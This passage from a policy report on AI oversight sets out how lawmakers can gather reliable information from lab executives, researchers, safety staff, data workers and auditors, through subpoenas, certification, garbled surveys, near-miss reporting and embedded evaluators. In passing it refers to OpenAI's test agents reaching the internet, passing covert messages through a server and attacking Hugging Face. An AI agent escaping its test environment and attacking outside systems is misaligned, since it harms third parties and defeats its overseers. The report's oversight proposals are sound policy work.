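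Executives' reassurances about safety rate low, partly because managers at NASA and in hospitals tended to be more optimistic than frontline staff. No group of insiders rates high for long-range forecasts, because none has yet shown that it predicts AI's effects better than outsiders do.

| Group | Observation | Account of practice | Judgement of adequacy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | High on meetings and decisions they took part in; low on tests, which they know from summaries | Medium: they know the official rules but may not see how staff follow them | Low when reassuring, because they answer for the result; high when admitting a specific failure | Medium on the company's own plans, which executives set; low on what AI will do, because they profit from some answers |
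| Model researchers | High on training and new abilities, which they see first | Medium: they know their own team's habits but may generalise to others | Medium: they understand the models but may be judging their own work | Medium for the next few months, because they see unreleased results; low beyond that |
| Safety staff | High on tests they ran and advice they gave | High on testing; low on why management released a model, which they often have to guess | Medium: they have the most relevant expertise, but there is no agreed standard and they may overrate their own field | Low: they know the dangers well but have no proven record of predicting them |
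| Data workers | High on guidelines and tasks, which they can often document | Medium: they know how their own project runs but not what the lab does with the results | Medium on their instructions and working conditions; low on models, whose training and tests they don't see | Low: they see too little of the technology's direction |
| Outside assessors | High on tests they ran; medium on what the lab told them | Medium: they see the lab briefly and on agreed terms | High when critical, because criticism puts their access at risk; low when they merely raise no objection | Low: they can compare several labs but have no proven record either |

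## How can policymakers get information from each group?

Insiders in every group are most reliable about what they saw or did themselves, so questions should start there. A witness who begins by calling her employer reckless may then remember mainly the facts that fit. If policymakers get her dates and documents first, they can judge her opinion against them. Interviewers should also ask every witness, "Did you see this yourself, and if not, who told you?" Without the answer, nobody can tell later whether two witnesses' accounts came from the same source.

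### Executives: subpoenas and signatures

A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents. Congressional committees, state attorneys general and some city councils can issue them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts that Congress will issue many more once Democrats take control in January.

Committees should get documents before testimony, because members who have read an executive's emails can ask about specific ones. They also need to word the request well. For example, a demand for every written staff warning about monitoring in the past year would have covered the emails missing from OpenAI's August reply to Representative Casar.

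Specific questions produce answers that somebody can check. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to a firm called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on this in December and later accused him of lying to Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues. Delivery records and a count of the chips could show who is right, but no record could settle a general claim that Nvidia takes export rules seriously.

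Regular reports can reach policymakers earlier than subpoenas, which usually come after someone suspects a problem. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Kodama and Chen explain that these summaries are due every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The state therefore hears about internal use even when no release is planned, but the reports contain only the company's summary of its own assessment.

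SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it might qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceptively subverted the company's controls, and lawyers could dispute whether they did. The EU's Code of Practice is clearer. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and must eventually explain the root cause.

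California may close the gap. The state's November recommendations include wider incident reporting and compulsory outside testing at every stage from training to release (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, also lists better information about serious incidents among California's remaining needs.

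Legislators could make the quarterly summaries more reliable by requiring an executive to sign them. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, take responsibility for the company's internal controls, and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the offence is wilful.

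The part about controls is the most useful for AI. If executives vouched only for what they knew, they would be safer knowing less. They also vouch for the system that brings them information, so many ask their subordinates to sign for their own departments. Policymakers could require an AI lab's chief executive to certify that she has read the testers' own conclusions, and to attach every written objection from safety staff. The manager who turned "forty attempts were too few" into a green cell could then hide the objection only by leaving it off a list that his boss was about to sign.

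Certification doesn't always work. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the rule, blamed his subordinates for the company's fraud. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Certifying that a model is "safe" would also work badly, because AI has no equivalent of accounting rules. Executives should instead certify facts, such as how many days the testing took.

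A committee could ask an executive or director:

- "On what date did you first learn that agents had reached the internet during a test, and who told you?"
- "Which employees have warned you in writing about testing or monitoring in the past year, and what did you reply?"
- "Which release dates have you moved because of a test result?"
- "What result would make you stop training the model you are working on now?"

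### Researchers and safety staff: confidential interviews

Subpoenas suit researchers and safety staff less well, because testifying in public can end their careers. A confidential interview is safer, especially if nobody can tell who asked to be heard. An investigator could get a staff list from the company, draw names at random from every team, and speak to each person alone, away from the office and without company lawyers. Being interviewed would then not identify anyone as having concerns.

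Investigators don't need to interview many employees. If one employee in ten has seen a problem, 30 random interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one who has. That employee still has to decide to mention it, which depends partly on whether the law protects her from retaliation. Investigators should also ask whether anyone briefed her beforehand, as Boeing's lawyers did with some of the staff the FAA's panel interviewed.

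Questions for model researchers could include:

- "Of the last ten code changes you approved, how many did you read in full?"
- "What has the newest model done in the past month that surprised you, and where is the log?"
- "Which planned checks has your team skipped or shortened this year?"
- "If you could delay the current training run by a month, would you, and what would you do with the time?"

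Safety staff know more about the release, so the questions for them should be different:

- "When did you receive the final version of the model, and when did the company release it?"
- "What did you recommend in writing, and how did the summary for management describe it?"
- "How many of the last ten releases did you object to?"
- "What further test would have changed your mind?"

Former staff can answer the same questions if the interviewer adds dates. For example, an interviewer could ask someone who left in summer 2025, "How did your team review code in spring 2025?"

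### How a garbled survey works

Interviewing people at random hides who came forward, but the interviewer still knows what each person said. A garbled survey can also hide what each person said by randomly changing some answers according to a known rule, so no single answer can incriminate the person who gave it.

Every employee might answer this question on a computer: "In the past three months, have you seen anyone skip a test that our safety framework requires?" The computer records each "yes" as given, but changes a share *g* of the "no" answers to "yes" before storing them. Everyone knows this rule in advance, so if a manager later finds a "yes" next to an employee's name, the employee can say that the computer put it there.

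The survey's organisers can still work out how many people really said yes. If the true rate is *t*, the recorded rate *r* is made up of the real "yes" answers and the converted "no" answers:

r = t + g(1 − t), so t = (r − g)/(1 − g)

If ten of 100 employees have seen a skipped test and *g* is 0.20, the computer records the ten real "yes" answers and changes 18 of the 90 "no" answers to "yes", so *r* is 0.28. The formula gives (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%, which is the true share.

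The protection is only partial. Ten of the 28 recorded "yes" answers are real, so seeing one would raise a manager's estimate of the chance that the employee's real answer was yes from 10% to 36%. The likelihood ratio of a recorded "yes" is 1/*g*, which is 5 here. A larger *g* protects people better but gives the organisers less information.

### Why random error can produce more information

The theory behind this comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), in which the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel consider a manager who threatens to punish his staff if an inspector turns up. If inspectors come only after a complaint, a visit proves that somebody complained. The threat can then keep everyone quiet without the manager ever having to carry it out.

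If inspectors sometimes come when nobody has complained, the same manager has to either punish staff who kept quiet or drop the threat. Punishing people loses him good workers or annoys the rest, so he has to threaten less. The economists concluded that an authority can learn more if its response depends less on complaints. An AI regulator could use this result without running a survey, by investigating a few randomly chosen releases every year. Managers could then no longer infer from an investigation that someone had talked.

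*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment that tested the survey version with a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their direct supervisors, according to VoxDev, a site about development economics. They randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of survey techniques, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Some workers answered direct questions, while others answered questions with garbling.

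| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | About 6% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | About 7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | About 14% |

González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues also tried building rapport with workers and not recording which team each worker belonged to, but they write in another version of the paper that neither increased reporting. This matters for AI labs because their internal surveys usually offer only a promise of confidentiality. Promises and a friendly interviewer may increase reporting much less than a rule that makes it impossible to prove what anyone said.

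The experiment can't show that all the extra reports were true, because garbling also makes a false accusation safer. It took place at one company, among people who were much easier to replace than AI researchers. Lab staff may be less afraid of their managers, so garbling might change their answers less. A lab or regulator could test this cheaply by asking half the staff directly and half with garbling. A large difference between the two groups would suggest that people were holding back.

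The method works poorly for small teams. In a team of 20 where nobody has seen a skipped test, the computer will record four "yes" answers on average, and six or more about one time in five. Six would suggest that 12.5% of the team had seen one. If two people have seen one, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so a regulator could hardly distinguish two witnesses from none. In a company of 2,000 where 10% have seen one, the typical error is about one point. Many safety teams are small, so a regulator would usually have to combine them or settle for a figure for the whole company.

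Repeating the survey doesn't solve this, and it can reveal employees' true answers. If the computer makes a fresh random choice each quarter, someone who truthfully answers "no" four times has only a 1 in 625 chance of four recorded "yes" answers. A manager who saw four would therefore have strong reason to think the employee's true answer was "yes". The computer can prevent this by making one random choice for each employee and reusing it each quarter, but then asking again adds no precision.

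No frontier lab is known to have run a garbled survey. The closest thing is an anonymous online survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report on the survey but does not appear to have published any results.

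Because respondents volunteer, the survey can't show how common a concern is. It is also difficult to check that anonymous respondents really work at a lab, so AIWI includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. On the same page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". These may be different kinds of metadata, but a nervous employee could reasonably decide not to take part. AIWI could avoid some of these problems if a lab gave it a staff list and let it invite people at random.

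### Reporting near misses without fear of punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

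The disaster helped persuade the US government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected accounts of near misses since 1976. NASA runs it, because pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, sends out alerts about urgent hazards and publishes many of the reports in a database.

Pilots who report within ten days get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that they broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licences if the violation was unintentional and they had a clean record for the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send around 100,000 reports a year, and the total has passed two million.

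Nobody knows how many crashes this reporting has prevented. Because it is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. But the reports can show that a hazard exists and how it arises, and that is often enough information to fix it.

AI companies have had near misses that others might have learned about through a shared reporting system. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using a software server to pass messages. If Meta or Anthropic had reported through this system that the contractor Irregular had made a mistake with internet access, the other company might have checked its own tests in time.

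A version for AI would need a neutral body to receive the reports. It would also need to give immunity from punishment by the employer as well as the regulator, because a lab can fire a researcher even if the state doesn't fine anyone. Legislators should exclude deliberate violations from this immunity and keep the existing deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Otherwise, a company could report something it was hiding and claim immunity for it.

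Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. A pilot's report is one of 100,000, while readers could often guess which of half a dozen labs had sent a report about agents taking over a server. The neutral body could delay publication, combine similar incidents, or share details only with safety staff at other labs. Each of these would make the reports less useful to the public, but the reports might still help prevent an accident.

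### Paying for tips

Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid people for original information that leads to successful enforcement. If the penalties exceed $1 million, a whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In the 2024 financial year, the commission received about 25,000 tips and awarded $255 million to 47 people. Anyone who reports through a lawyer can stay anonymous to the commission until it is time to collect an award.

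More than 14,000 of those 25,000 tips came from two people. Weak tips still take less work to handle than the total suggests. If each tip took half an hour to read, six or seven full-time staff could read all 25,000 in a year. A new AI office would have fewer people who could recognise a good tip, so it should ask at the start for a date, a document or the name of a system, and look first at the tips that include one.

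Paying people also gives them a reason to wait while a violation grows, or to go to the government without telling anyone who could fix it sooner. To address the second problem, the commission treats people who report internally first as if they had contacted it on the same day, provided they report to it within 120 days.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme already covers AI companies that mislead investors. Its method of paying whistleblowers a share of fines would work less well for safety laws. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one fine would be at most $300,000, and a researcher at a leading lab could lose more than that in unvested stock. If the danger was lawful, there would be no fine to share. Legislators could instead offer fixed rewards for information that led a regulator to stop a release or require a repair.

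### Contractors: a way around the supplier

A data worker's supplier depends on the lab for business, so it has little reason to pass on a complaint that would annoy the lab. The worker therefore needs someone else to contact. A lab could link to its own reporting channel on the page where data workers receive their tasks, next to the regulator's contact details. The EU's AI Office already has an online tool for whistleblowers, as Kodama and Chen point out. For workers in Nairobi or Manila, the channel has to work in their languages and accept reports from a phone.

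Contracts matter as much as reporting channels. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can use broad confidentiality agreements to get around whistleblower laws unless the law makes such terms unenforceable. One model is US government contracts, which have for years barred contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting fraud or waste to investigators, and which require contractors to apply the same rule to subcontractors. A government that buys AI could extend that clause to cover reports about safety, and labs could put it in their contracts with suppliers without waiting for a law.

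Possible questions for a data worker are:

- "What has changed in your guidelines in the past six months, and do you have both versions?"
- "What have you seen in your tasks that you thought someone should know about?"
- "Whom can you tell without going through your supplier, and what happened the last time somebody did?"

Outside assessors need similar terms, and some of them are about to sign new contracts. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The underlying accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. Each contract should at least allow the auditor to give a regulator anything the company removes from the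 published report. A legislator could then ask:

- "What did you request and not receive?"
- "Which of your findings rest only on the company's word?"
- "What changed between your first draft and the published version, and who asked for it?"
- "Which conclusion would you most like another team to check?"

### Government evaluators inside the labs

Most of these methods depend on somebody deciding to speak or knowing what to ask for. A regulator can also place its own people inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. They work at the plant every day, make unannounced rounds, read its logs and sit in on meetings. The government employs them, and the plant can't dismiss them for asking unwelcome questions.

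Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want something similar for AI. Their SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The two other major bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would instead rely on independent organisations, according to Hashim and colleagues. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Jacobs, 2026), Maloy describes the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", and Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself.

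In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026).

An evaluator working at OpenAI's offices with access to its security alerts could have learned about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. She might have made the same mistake as the on-call staff. But her career wouldn't have depended on the release date, and she could have asked at the next meeting whether the leaders had heard about the message board. Staff could also talk to her during ordinary work, without a meeting that marked them out as whistleblowers.

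Companies will object that evaluators could leak their trade secrets. That risk is real, but governments already handle secrets from drug makers and weapons contractors, and officials who leak them can go to prison. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a secure government office for whistleblower reports, which would ease the same worry, particularly if it were the only channel with legal protection. That restriction would have a serious drawback, though, because the law would not protect whistleblowers who went to a journalist after the office ignored them.

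Security is the stronger objection. A foreign government could bribe or hack each additional person with access to a model, and an evaluator who moved between labs would know the weaknesses of several. The risk is smaller if evaluators use the company's computers and never take the model away, as METR's team at Anthropic does. Anthropic already gives its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so a few more readers with government clearances would add little risk.

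Capture is harder to prevent. An inspector who eats lunch with the same engineers for years may start to see problems as they do. Nuclear inspectors move to another site after a few years for this reason, but rotation isn't enough. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been on site throughout. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the plant postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner, and its inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced that decision.

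AI has an additional problem because the few people with the skills to assess it often move between the labs and the organizations that evaluate or regulate them. *Trust but Verify* names 18 writers and advisers, of whom one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the labs' risk summaries. An evaluator who hopes to work for a lab may not want to embarrass it, though these moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased. Barring evaluators from lab jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, if the government paid well enough to recruit people under those terms.

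Politicians can capture evaluators too. The government's AI testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If that office wants American companies to release models quickly, government evaluators could face the same pressure as a company's own testers.

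Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, questions whether the science of testing is good enough.

These problems are a reason to use several kinds of evaluator, each funded by a different source, and to let each publish its disagreements with the others. If government evaluators, a private auditor and the lab's own testers all had to write up their findings before a release, a captured evaluator's report would stand out whenever the others had found a fault. Legislators shouldn't wait for these evaluators before using the other methods. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, while a committee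 could issue its first subpoenas and start interviewing staff within weeks.
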